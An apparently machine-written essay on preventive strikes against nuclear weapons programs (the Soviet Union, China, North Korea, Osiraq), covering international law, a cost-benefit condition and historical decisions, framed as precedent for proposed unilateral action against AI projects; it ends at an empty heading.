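# Preventive Strikes on Nuclear Weapons Programs as Precedents for Unilateral Action Against AI Projects

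## What a preventive strike is and what it tries to stop

A preventive strike on a nuclear weapons program is an attack by one state on another's reactors, centrifuges, laboratories or scientists, meant to keep the other from getting a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Osiraq in 1981 and a Syrian one at al-Kibar in 2007. Around 2007–2010, Stuxnet, malware that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke centrifuges in Iran, and in June 2025 both countries openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that states sabotage or strike artificial intelligence projects that they judge too dangerous. The nuclear cases are the closest available precedents for judging those proposals.

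Preventive strikes on nuclear programs and unilateral action against AI projects both raise the questions of whether a state may use force to stop another's project that it judges too dangerous, and whether force works. A strike's legality does not determine its effect, since an unlawful strike may still set a program back by years and one with a respectable legal case may achieve nothing. Each attack therefore raises separate questions about how the attacker decided that the danger was great enough, how the attack was judged by other states and under international law, and what happened to the program afterwards.

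### Sooner rather than later

Governments often call all such attacks "pre-emptive", but strategists mostly do not. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and colleagues, keeps that word for an attack made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack, when the attacker wants to hit first. Its standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat, usually an expected shift in the balance of power, and the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. The study's example is Israel's 1981 strike on Osiraq, when Iraq was not about to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon because it had none.

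The strategist Colin Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes pre-emption from prevention more sharply. In pre-emption, the enemy has already chosen war, and the victim can decide only whether to strike before or after being hit. Prevention is "a war of discretion", which he also describes as shooting on suspicion, and the more distant the threat, the more the case for war depends on guesswork. Mueller and colleagues place the two on a continuum, while Gray treats them as different in kind, but they agree that attacks on unfinished nuclear programs are preventive. Every strike named above was preventive in this sense, whatever the attacker called it.

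### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two most important kinds are plutonium-239 and uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, and states obtain them in different ways.

Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Uranium-235 exists in nature, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the other 99.3% is of no use in a bomb core. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which slightly separates the lighter atoms from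 the heavier ones. Uranium is weapons grade when it reaches about 90% uranium-235.

For an attacker, the plutonium and uranium routes differ mainly in how easily outsiders can detect them. A reactor is a large building that takes years to construct, and satellites can follow the work. It needs cooling and gives off heat once it runs. Reprocessing releases radioactive gases that instruments can sometimes detect at a distance. A centrifuge hall needs little power for its output, leaks very little, and can be put in an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain. A state on the plutonium route therefore presents one conspicuous target, while a state on the uranium route may have several, some of them unknown to outsiders. Bombing a reactor also becomes much more hazardous once it has run, because the strike may scatter radioactive material.

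The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programs under agreements with the states that run them. People cite two of its figures in almost every argument about how close a country is to a bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or above). The IAEA calls each amount a "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount for which nobody can rule out the possibility of making an explosive device. For uranium enriched below 20%, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

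George Moore (2025) argues in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that these numbers exist to set how often inspectors must visit, and that people are wrong to read them as the amount a bomb needs or as the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's number. If the IAEA adopted that value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small. Critics writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center would cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values by a factor of about eight, which would put plutonium at roughly 1 kg. A government that believes the lower figures will consider a rival dangerous well before a government that uses the official table does.

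A state that has nuclear material must still turn it into a weapon. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to convert its material into finished metal components: 7–10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and 3–12 months from uranium containing less than 20% uranium-235. These estimates assume that all the conversion plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, and that it has already built and tested the bomb's non-nuclear parts. They also exclude the time needed for assembly. A state that has not yet designed the shaped explosives, detonators and neutron source must still do so, and then build a warhead that an aircraft or missile can carry. Breakout time, the figure usually quoted, is only the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one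 bomb, so it is always shorter than the time needed to make a usable weapon.

Attackers target the production of fissile material because it requires large, specialised plants, whereas a few dozen people in unremarkable buildings can do much of the design work. A strike therefore typically leaves most or all of the knowledge intact.

IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, aim to detect three things: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. The agency began to pursue the third aim seriously only in the 1990s, after hidden programs came to light in states under full safeguards. Inspectors can deter a state by raising the risk of early detection, but they have no power to stop it, and the agency does not claim to provide absolute assurance. When the agency analyses how a state might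 acquire a bomb, it deliberately does not judge whether the state intends to do so. A government considering an attack needs that judgement and has to get it from its own intelligence services.

### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, in force since 1945, requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or independence of any state. There are two accepted exceptions. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Security Council may find a threat to the peace and order military action itself. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted. No state has obtained the Council's authorisation for any of the strikes named above, so the legal argument is nearly always about Article 51, and specifically about imminence, meaning how close an attack must be before the victim may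 use force.

An older formula for self-defence influences this whole discussion. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *The Law of the Day*, a study of the affair, identifies three requirements in Webster's letter: force must be necessary, it must be proportionate ("nothing unreasonable or excessive"), and the danger must be imminent.

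Lawyers today disagree over the third requirement. The strictest reading takes Article 51 literally and requires that an armed attack has already occurred. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, which defends a wider view, cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on paramilitary activities in Nicaragua as support for the strict one. But the Court expressly gave no view on imminent attacks because neither party had raised the issue, so the judgment is weaker support than it appears.

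Most writers accept the middle reading, which allows a state to act when an attack is about to occur. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at Amsterdam, finds broad agreement that self-defence allows action on clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. That is somewhat looser than Webster's "no moment for deliberation", but somebody must still be preparing an attack.

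The widest reading of imminence counts an attack as imminent if this is the last chance to avert it, even if the attack might be years away. Supporters ask for a record of hostility, a capability that will exist in the foreseeable future, and the absence of other means. This reading appeals in the nuclear case because a state that waits until its enemy is fuelling the missile may be too late, and may have lost the chance to bomb the plant long before. The objection is that every weapons program has some last convenient moment to attack it, including programs whose owners would never use what they build. Gill thinks that dropping the requirement that an attack be close in time would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". He thinks even a narrower version needs persuasive evidence that the target has taken concrete steps towards an attack.

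Openly preventive self-defence goes further, allowing force against threats that may take shape later. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose survey of the positions Middle East Eye reported during the 2025 war, notes that some consider this lawful but rejects their view. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany disagreed with him in Just Security about much else, but agreed that force against a future threat that is not imminent is unlawful. Gray is the real dissenter among the sources here. He calls prevention "legal, or legal enough" and cites the former secretary of state Elihu Root, who argued in 1914 that a state must be free to act while precautions are still possible. Gray concedes that on his reading the law places no constraint on a state's resort to force. This seriously weakens his argument, since a rule that forbids nothing is hardly an interpretation of Article 2(4).

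Besides imminence, a state must show necessity, meaning that no peaceful course would have averted the attack, and proportionality, meaning that it used no more force than averting the attack required. A government has trouble showing necessity if it bombs while talks are making progress, or proportionality if it bombs far more than the program.

Gill finds no sign that states have created an exception to the ban on force for strikes on nuclear programs, which he calls "forcible counterproliferation." Most states regard the ban as a norm from which no one may derogate, so nearly all states would have to accept an exception, and silence after a strike does not amount to acceptance. He does allow a grey area of acts that lacked a clear legal basis but that other states more or less tolerated, such as the US naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. He argues that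 in those cases a negotiated settlement was practically out of reach and the force stayed within what the emergency required.

### When an attack pays

Set the law aside for a moment and look at the decision as the attacker would. A simple condition captures most of it. An attack pays only if

p × d × H > C

where p is the probability that the program would yield the feared weapon, H is the harm if it did, d is the share of that harm the attack averts, and C is the attack's full cost, including retaliation and the risk that the target starts again faster and in secret.

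As an illustration with invented numbers, let H be 1,000 and C be 150, in arbitrary units, and let p be 0.4. If the strike would avert half the harm, d is 0.5 and the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 200. That exceeds 150, so the strike is worthwhile. Now suppose the target has a second site that the bombers cannot reach, and d is really 0.25. The left side falls to 100, which is 50 less than C, so the strike is no longer worthwhile, even though the weapon is as likely as before and would do as much harm. With these values of H, p and C, the strike is worthwhile only if d is above 0.375.

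Public argument about preventive strikes focuses on p and H, meaning how close the enemy is and how terrible the result would be. But if d is near zero, the attack is not justified however large H is, and d is hard to estimate. A strike that delays a program by three years prevents a lot of harm if a settlement or a new government arrives in that time, but little if the state just rebuilds. The terms are also linked, because a government determined enough to make p high is likely to rebuild, which lowers d. C falls partly on countries that had no say, so an attacker that counts only its own losses will strike too readily.

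The strategists' criteria fit this frame fairly well. RAND's study bases the decision on how certain the threat is and how much the state would gain by striking first, and it warns that political consequences can outweigh a large military advantage. Israel chose not to pre-empt Egypt in October 1973 for that reason. Gray, who is far more supportive of prevention, still asks that the expected benefits be "far greater" than the drawbacks, that military success be highly probable, and that other instruments be likely to fail. He thinks the intelligence must be good enough but need not be perfect.

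It is hard to say how good the attacker's information must be, because the target knows that the attacker is guessing. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this problem in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, one state can invest in a weapon that would shift the balance of power, and its rival must decide whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival sees any such investment at once, there is no war. When the rival would lose less from war than from the shift, its threat to attack is credible, so the first state does not build. When the rival would lose more from war, the first state builds and the rival accepts it.

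War becomes possible when a state can hide its investment in a weapon. If its rival never attacked on ambiguous evidence, the state would build in secret and present a finished weapon, but if the state never built, the rival would have no reason to attack. Neither pattern can last, so in equilibrium the state sometimes builds and the rival sometimes attacks without proof, including when the state is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the 2003 US invasion of Iraq.

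They also find, less obviously, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. The attack condition shows why, if one simplifies their model and treats p as the chance that the target is building a weapon. A rival that is just willing to attack on ambiguous evidence has p = C ÷ (d × H). With the invented numbers above and d at 0.5, p is 0.30, so seven in ten such attacks would hit a state with no weapon under way. If d rises to 0.9, the attacker needs less evidence to strike, so p drops to about 0.17 and five in six attacks would be mistakes. Inspections make hidden investment harder, but in this model openness keeps a state from arming only if its rival could and would attack.

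## Strikes considered and rejected, 1945–1994

Governments have considered many more preventive strikes on nuclear programs than they have carried out. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the 2025 attacks on Iran, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, and he finds only a handful outside such wars. He also lists the attacks that governments seriously considered and then dropped, whose targets include the Soviet Union, China and North Korea.

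The dropped plans affect how much anyone can learn from Osiraq or al-Kibar. A government that weighs an attack even roughly will strike where one raid can do a lot of damage and the target can do little to retaliate, and will hold back elsewhere. Judging preventive strikes only by the ones that happened therefore leaves out the cases where governments expected a strike to do less damage or bring more retaliation.

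### The Soviet Union, 1945–1955

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its officials knew this monopoly would end, and some wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, said in September 1945 that the country should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. In June 1948 the faculty and students of the Air War College concluded that only military action before the Soviets had such weapons would make the United States secure. They feared a government they thought implacably hostile, possibly irrational, and soon able to destroy American cities without warning. Most of these proposals were for a general war rather than a much smaller raid on a few plants.

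The United States was in no position to fight a preventive war. According to RAND's study of striking first, it had two nuclear weapons at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. In December 1946 the Air Force had thirty bombers that could carry them, and crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach many Soviet targets. Planners chose targets from prewar maps and material the Germans had collected during the war, which was a poor basis for finding a secret weapons program.

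In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the planned atomic offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee said the offensive would not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army would still be able to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East.

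The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than Washington had expected. In April 1950 President Truman approved a policy paper, NSC-68, that renounced preventive war, but calls for one grew louder after the Korean War began in June. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a crowd in Boston that Americans should become "the first aggressor for peace". Truman reprimanded him, and the Air Force dismissed the head of its university for telling a reporter that he was ready to bomb the Soviet Union.

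Eisenhower gave preventive war more thought. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets exploded a far more powerful device, he wrote to his secretary of state that staying ready for war indefinitely might prove unbearable. If it did, he wrote, the country would have to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment. The United States had about 1,000 bombs by then. Eisenhower formally rejected preventive war in January 1955. The next month, Pentagon analysts reported that even a full atomic offensive, which would cause 77 million casualties, including 60 million deaths, would give no high assurance of eliminating the Soviet atomic force.

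RAND finds that American military weakness counted for less in the early refusals than one would expect, because the size of the stockpile was secret. Most opponents of preventive war did not know how few bombs there were, while the Air Force generals who argued for it did. The opponents mainly argued that starting such a war would be immoral. They also worried about what to do with a defeated Soviet Union (Eisenhower once remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one) and about the European allies, who would have suffered most of the retaliation.

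The fear that an atomic-armed Soviet Union would be recklessly aggressive proved wrong. Moscow was mostly careful with Washington, and deterrence held through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. RAND also argues that a preventive war would probably have left the Soviets in control of continental Europe. Harmon's findings make that plausible, but nobody can check it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange, but that does not show how likely one was.

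### China, 1963–1964

By the early 1960s the United States had plenty of bombs and much better reconnaissance, and the target, China, was far weaker. President Kennedy also wanted to act. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". He thought China would be America's main antagonist by the end of the decade and that a Chinese bomb would endanger the American position in Asia. Intelligence analysts added that other countries might follow China's example.

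McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that White House discussions of attacking China's nuclear program had been only talk. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), Burr and Richelson used newly declassified documents to show that officials had drawn up plans.

The intelligence behind those plans was bad. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' had. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane flying from Taiwan photographed a uranium-processing complex at Baotou, which they mistook for a plutonium reactor. They knew about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou but thought it was far from finished. American arms control officials estimated that it had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to reach weapons grade. Lanzhou made its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

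In April 1963, the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian officials a long list of ways to coerce China, ranging from propaganda and sabotage through blockade and conventional bombing to the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. They thought it unrealistic for the United States to use overt force alone, since China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. But they thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

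The Kennedy administration approached Moscow about China's nuclear program. Bundy raised the subject in May with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who would not discuss it. In July Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy at the nuclear test ban talks, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would "take Soviet action" or "accept U.S. action" against the program. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant bombing. Either way, Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

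Planning continued without the Soviets. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether anyone could fly 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as Baotou without losing the planes, and said he did not want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. That autumn a U-2 failed to get infrared pictures of Baotou that would show whether the supposed reactor was running, which would have put it off limits for an attack. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes. Burr and Richelson suggest that it needed so many sorties that the Chiefs proposed looking at nuclear weapons instead.

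In October 1963, Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, circulated the first careful study of what a Chinese bomb would change. He concluded that it would change very little. The United States could devastate China but China could not devastate the United States, so he thought Chinese leaders would have strong reasons not to use a nuclear weapon unless their own territory was under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this asymmetry. He expected China to keep fighting border wars and supporting revolutionaries much as before. He thought a nuclear test would help China politically by making its neighbours more inclined to accommodate it, but that the United States could largely counter this by reassuring its allies.

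In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He considered American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, agents already inside China, and a parachuted team of about 100 Taiwanese saboteurs. Success would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But Washington might not know all the sites, and a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In terms of the attack condition, Johnson had lowered the estimates of the harm from a Chinese bomb and the share of it that a strike would avert, and raised the estimate of the harm from the strike itself.

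In September 1964 a Pentagon official disagreed, calling this outlook "excessively cheery". He pointed out that the Soviet arsenal had also started small. He wanted a limited conventional raid on two key installations to delay the program by two to five years. Robert Johnson replied that one raid would not be enough. Others worried about the precedent and asked whether Egypt might then feel free to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities.

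President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson approved the same day. The advisers also agreed to approach Moscow once more, but ten days later Dobrynin made it clear to Bundy that he took the Chinese bomb for granted. An election was weeks away and Johnson was running as the peace candidate, but Burr and Richelson do not think anyone can say whether that determined the decision.

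China exploded its bomb on 16 October 1964. In August the CIA had predicted that China would not test before the end of the year, because it thought China could not have enough plutonium. American scientists learned that the bomb used uranium-235 only when they examined the debris. A raid on Baotou, the site the planners had discussed most, would have hit a supplier of the enrichment process but left the enrichment plant standing.

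China immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It went on to build a small deterrent and did not use it to coerce its neighbours, so Kennedy's worst fear was wrong and Robert Johnson's forecast was about right. The fear of proliferation proved more accurate. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and China reportedly helped Pakistan's program. RAND argues that these effects came too late to make a strike in 1964 look wise, which is fair if the strike would have delayed China's program by only five years.

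The Soviet Union later reconsidered and, according to Fuhrmann, seriously contemplated striking Chinese nuclear facilities itself during the border crisis of 1969. China had been a nuclear power for five years by then. Its weapons may have helped to deter an attack, but they did not stop Soviet leaders from considering one.

### North Korea, 1994

The North Korean crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at the country's nuclear plants and asked the Security Council to authorise special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Outsiders therefore had good reason to think it was hiding something, but they could not find out how much without the access it was refusing.

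The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defense secretary, later said that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". An attack would probably have required the cooperation of South Korea, whose capital lies within range of North Korean artillery. South Korea had itself considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991. Fuhrmann gives the expected military consequences as one reason why the United States held back. The United States also had a deal that North Korea would accept, which it had lacked with China in 1964. The Agreed Framework of 1994 ended the crisis for a time.

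North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the fear that it would get the bomb was justified. But the first test came twelve years after the 1994 crisis, and Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's program by four or five years. The agreement cannot be credited with all twelve years, and nobody knows how long a strike on Yongbyon would have delayed North Korea's program. The comparison still shows why a government should weigh a strike against the best available bargain rather than against doing nothing.

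### The targets that governments left alone

The Soviet Union, China and North Korea could all have done serious damage to the United States or its allies without using nuclear weapons. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 were much easier targets. Fuhrmann points out that each had one main facility whose loss would delay the whole program. Neither country was about to build a bomb.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. With the values used earlier, an attack was worthwhile only if it averted more than 37.5 percent of the harm. Suppose attacks on five possible targets would avert 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 percent. A sensible government attacks only the last two. Someone who studies those attacks will find that they averted 70 percent of the harm on average, although the average for all five targets is 40 percent. If the spared targets are also the ones best able to retaliate,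 that person will underestimate the danger of retaliation too. Anyone who uses Osiraq as a precedent for attacking a stronger state, including the nuclear-armed states that host the leading AI projects, is likely to make both mistakes.

States sometimes attack targets that can hit back. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 although it had missiles that could reach Israel. Governments have also spared targets for reasons other than fear of retaliation. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to attack a South African nuclear plant but did not get the American help it asked for. South Africa could hardly have retaliated against Moscow. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation, though a raid might well have started a war too.

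In the three main cases, the risk of retaliation, doubtful results, reluctant partners and moral objections all weighed against a strike, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of these reasons. The list of refusals is also incomplete, because historians learn of most abandoned plans only when governments open their files. Washington and Taiwan agreed to study commando raids on China's nuclear sites, but details of the study group's work were still unavailable when Burr and Richelson wrote 37 years later.

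## The Osiraq raid of 1981 and the world's response

Advocates of preventive strikes often point to Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor on 7 June 1981 as proof that such strikes work. Iraq could not easily retaliate because it had no border with Israel, had no missiles that could reach it, and was fighting Iran. Even so, Israel debated the attack for years, and some of its ministers and intelligence chiefs opposed it.

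### The reactor, its fuel and its inspectors

Iraq first asked France for a gas-cooled graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium, and for a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. France refused both. In November 1975 the two governments signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation, and in 1976 Iraq bought a copy of Osiris, a French research reactor. The French called the copy Osirak (often spelled Osiraq), and Iraq called it Tammuz 1. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it had a power of 40 megawatts. It stood at the Tuwaitha research centre, about 17 km from Baghdad.

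A reactor of this kind provides two sources of fissile material for a bomb. Sigvard Eklund, the director general of the IAEA, described both at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), twelve days after the raid.

One possible source of bomb material was the reactor's fuel. Osiraq was to run on uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is already weapons grade, so Iraq could have tried to take the fuel elements apart and recover the uranium. France agreed to supply 72 kg in six deliveries, but the contract reportedly allowed no more than two loadings, about 24 kg, in Iraq at any one time. That amount contains roughly 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Only the first delivery, of about 12 kg, had arrived by June 1981. By the much lower thresholds that the agency's critics propose, even 12 kg would have been enough for a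 bomb.

The other source is plutonium. Highly enriched fuel produces very little of it because the fuel contains little uranium-238. To make more, Iraq would have had to surround the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium. Eklund thought this could yield perhaps 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity, but said inspectors would notice a blanket of that size just by looking. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, said it would have taken decades to collect enough plutonium for a weapon there. The estimates probably differ so much because Eklund was describing a core surrounded by as much uranium as possible, while Wilson was describing the reactor as France designed it.

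Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Inspectors first visited the French reactors in September 1979, checked the fuel when it arrived in June 1980, and checked it again in January 1981, finding nothing missing. Roger Richter, a former inspector, told a US Senate committee after the raid that safeguards covered only part of the Iraqi installation and missed its most sensitive facilities. Eklund replied that Richter had never inspected Osiraq or worked on the Middle East.

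The inspections left a gap, even if Richter was wrong about Iraq. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn fresh highly enriched uranium into bomb components within weeks. Inspectors had last visited Tuwaitha in January and had postponed a visit planned for early June because it clashed with meetings in Vienna. A sudden seizure of the fuel could have succeeded between visits, if Iraq had everything else ready.

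The French were a bigger obstacle to a seizure than the inspectors. Anthony Fainberg, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, argued that Iraq could not have diverted fuel unnoticed with hundreds of foreign technicians on the site. France had also taken secret technical precautions. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction to declassified US files by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, mentions that, as one precaution, France could irradiate the fuel before shipping it, making it dangerously radioactive and much harder to turn into a bomb. French officials told the Americans about these measures, but it is unclear whether anyone told Israel.

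Even so, a US assessment written before the fuel arrived, and since released by the National Security Archive, found strong grounds to think that Iraq wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. It cited Iraq's regional ambitions, its stated intention to match Israel, and its interest in the necessary technology. But Iraq was shopping so widely that the analysts thought it might not yet have a fixed plan. They expected fissile material to be Iraq's greatest technical problem.

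### Sabotage, diplomacy and Iran's raid

Israel tried other means before it bombed the reactor. In April 1979, saboteurs blew up parts of the reactor core that were awaiting shipment at La Seyne-sur-Mer, France. In June 1980, assassins killed Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian scientist who led work on the Iraqi program, in a Paris hotel. Shafaq News attributes both attacks to Israel. The sabotage delayed Iraq's program somewhat and led France to add a clause to its agreement with Iraq under which French staff would supervise the reactor on site for ten years.

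Israeli diplomats meanwhile asked France, Italy and the United States to stop the project. Italy also worried the Carter administration, which believed that Italian firms had supplied technology that could help Iraq make plutonium. By the end of 1980, US intelligence thought Iraq might have received some plutonium from Italy. In July 1980 Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador in Israel, met Prime Minister Menachem Begin and then warned Washington that Israel might bomb the reactor. The United States pressed France and Italy, and Israel gave it time to do so. But the pressure was not effective, according to *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (Feith, 1981), a memo that Douglas Feith of the National Security Council staff drafted for President Reagan after the raid.

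In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that the United States also believed Iraq was seeking a nuclear weapons option, and that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about the situation. But he warned that hasty action would badly damage the prospects for peace in the Middle East.

Iran attacked the site first. On 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq invaded Iran, two Iranian Phantom jets bombed Tuwaitha in the first attack on a nuclear reactor anywhere. The Iranians did not know whether Iraq had already loaded the reactor's fuel, so they aimed at the laboratories and the control building instead to avoid spreading radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid did little damage, although by one estimate it stopped work for about three months. The French and Italian technicians left, and some returned in February 1981 to begin repairs.

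Iraq accused Israel of involvement. According to Time's *Attack*, Israel's acting defence minister, Mordechai Zipori, called the charge an "anti-Semitic blood libel". But at the start of the war, Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Israeli military intelligence, had publicly urged Iran to bomb the reactor.

Iran and Israel attacked the same reactor within nine months of each other for much the same reason, but their legal positions were very different. Israel had to justify its use of force by pointing to a future danger, while Iran did not because it was fighting off an invasion.

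### How Israel decided

According to RAND's study of striking first, Begin had concluded by spring 1979 that Israel would have to attack. In October 1980 his cabinet voted ten to six to do so.

Israeli estimates of when Iraq could have a bomb differed widely. Saguy thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material and wanted to keep looking for a solution short of force. Time described an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small weapons within a year. Begin based his order to attack on a worst-case estimate of one to two years.

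A difference this large may reflect different assumptions about where Iraq would get its material. Iraq could have had a bomb within a year or two only if it seized the French fuel, while making plutonium in the reactor would have taken much longer. If so, Begin's reason for hurrying did not fit his target well, because destroying the reactor would end plutonium production and make further uranium deliveries unlikely, but would not remove the uranium already in Iraq.

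Accounts conflict over what Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, advised. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman writes that in October 1980 Hofi told Begin that assassination and sabotage could not stop the program and that only an air strike would. Rodger Claire's history of the raid describes both Hofi and Saguy pressing Begin to call it off. Hofi may have changed his mind or, as Claire also suggests, been playing for time while the air force prepared.

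Opponents of the raid included Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, the former defence minister Ezer Weizman and the former foreign minister Moshe Dayan. RAND finds that supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about the political damage. Opponents feared that bombing Iraq would wreck the new peace with Egypt, alarm the Arab states and harm relations with France. Begin and his agriculture minister, Ariel Sharon, expected much less trouble. In the attack condition, this is mainly a disagreement about C, the full cost of the attack. Saguy also disagreed about the danger, because he estimated that Israel had several more years to find an alternative.

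Israel timed the raid to hit the reactor before Iraq started it. Begin said bombing a running reactor could spread lethal contamination as far as Baghdad. In October 1980 the Mossad reported that Iraq would have the reactor fuelled and running by June 1981. After the raid, Lewis cabled that the Americans agreed with Israel that the reactor could have been running within weeks, once the remaining fuel arrived and technicians installed it. French technicians later said they had not expected to start it until the end of 1981.

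Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the bombers and later headed Israeli military intelligence, writes in *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), an essay for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, that an attack early in a program is feasible but has little legitimacy. By the time the danger is plain enough to make an attack legitimate, he adds, the reactor is running and an attack is no longer possible.

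Israel's threshold of danger was therefore the last date on which it thought it could bomb the reactor safely, and Iraq might still have been years from a bomb on that date. Israel's case relied heavily on this deadline, and there is good reason to doubt it. Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service found it most unlikely that bombing the reactor while it was running would have caused lethal exposures in Baghdad, though it might have exposed people at the site. Herbert Goldstein of Columbia University reached a similar conclusion. If they were right, Israel could have waited longer, though a later strike would have caused some contamination around Tuwaitha and more international anger. Begin may have believed his warning, but the physical deadline was less strict than he said.

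The Israeli election on 30 June 1981 may also have been a motive for the strike. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reports that Shimon Peres, leader of the opposition Labor Party, had opposed the strike beforehand and called it a political ploy afterwards. Begin's Likud party had been losing but won the election by one seat.

The cabinet had voted for the attack eight months earlier, so the election cannot explain that decision. It may help explain why Begin chose June, but he could have hurried either to win votes or because he feared that his successor would cancel the raid. There is better evidence that the election affected what he did after the raid. The government had decided not to claim responsibility. Begin claimed it anyway, and Yadlin thinks he did so because of the election.

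### The raid and the Begin Doctrine

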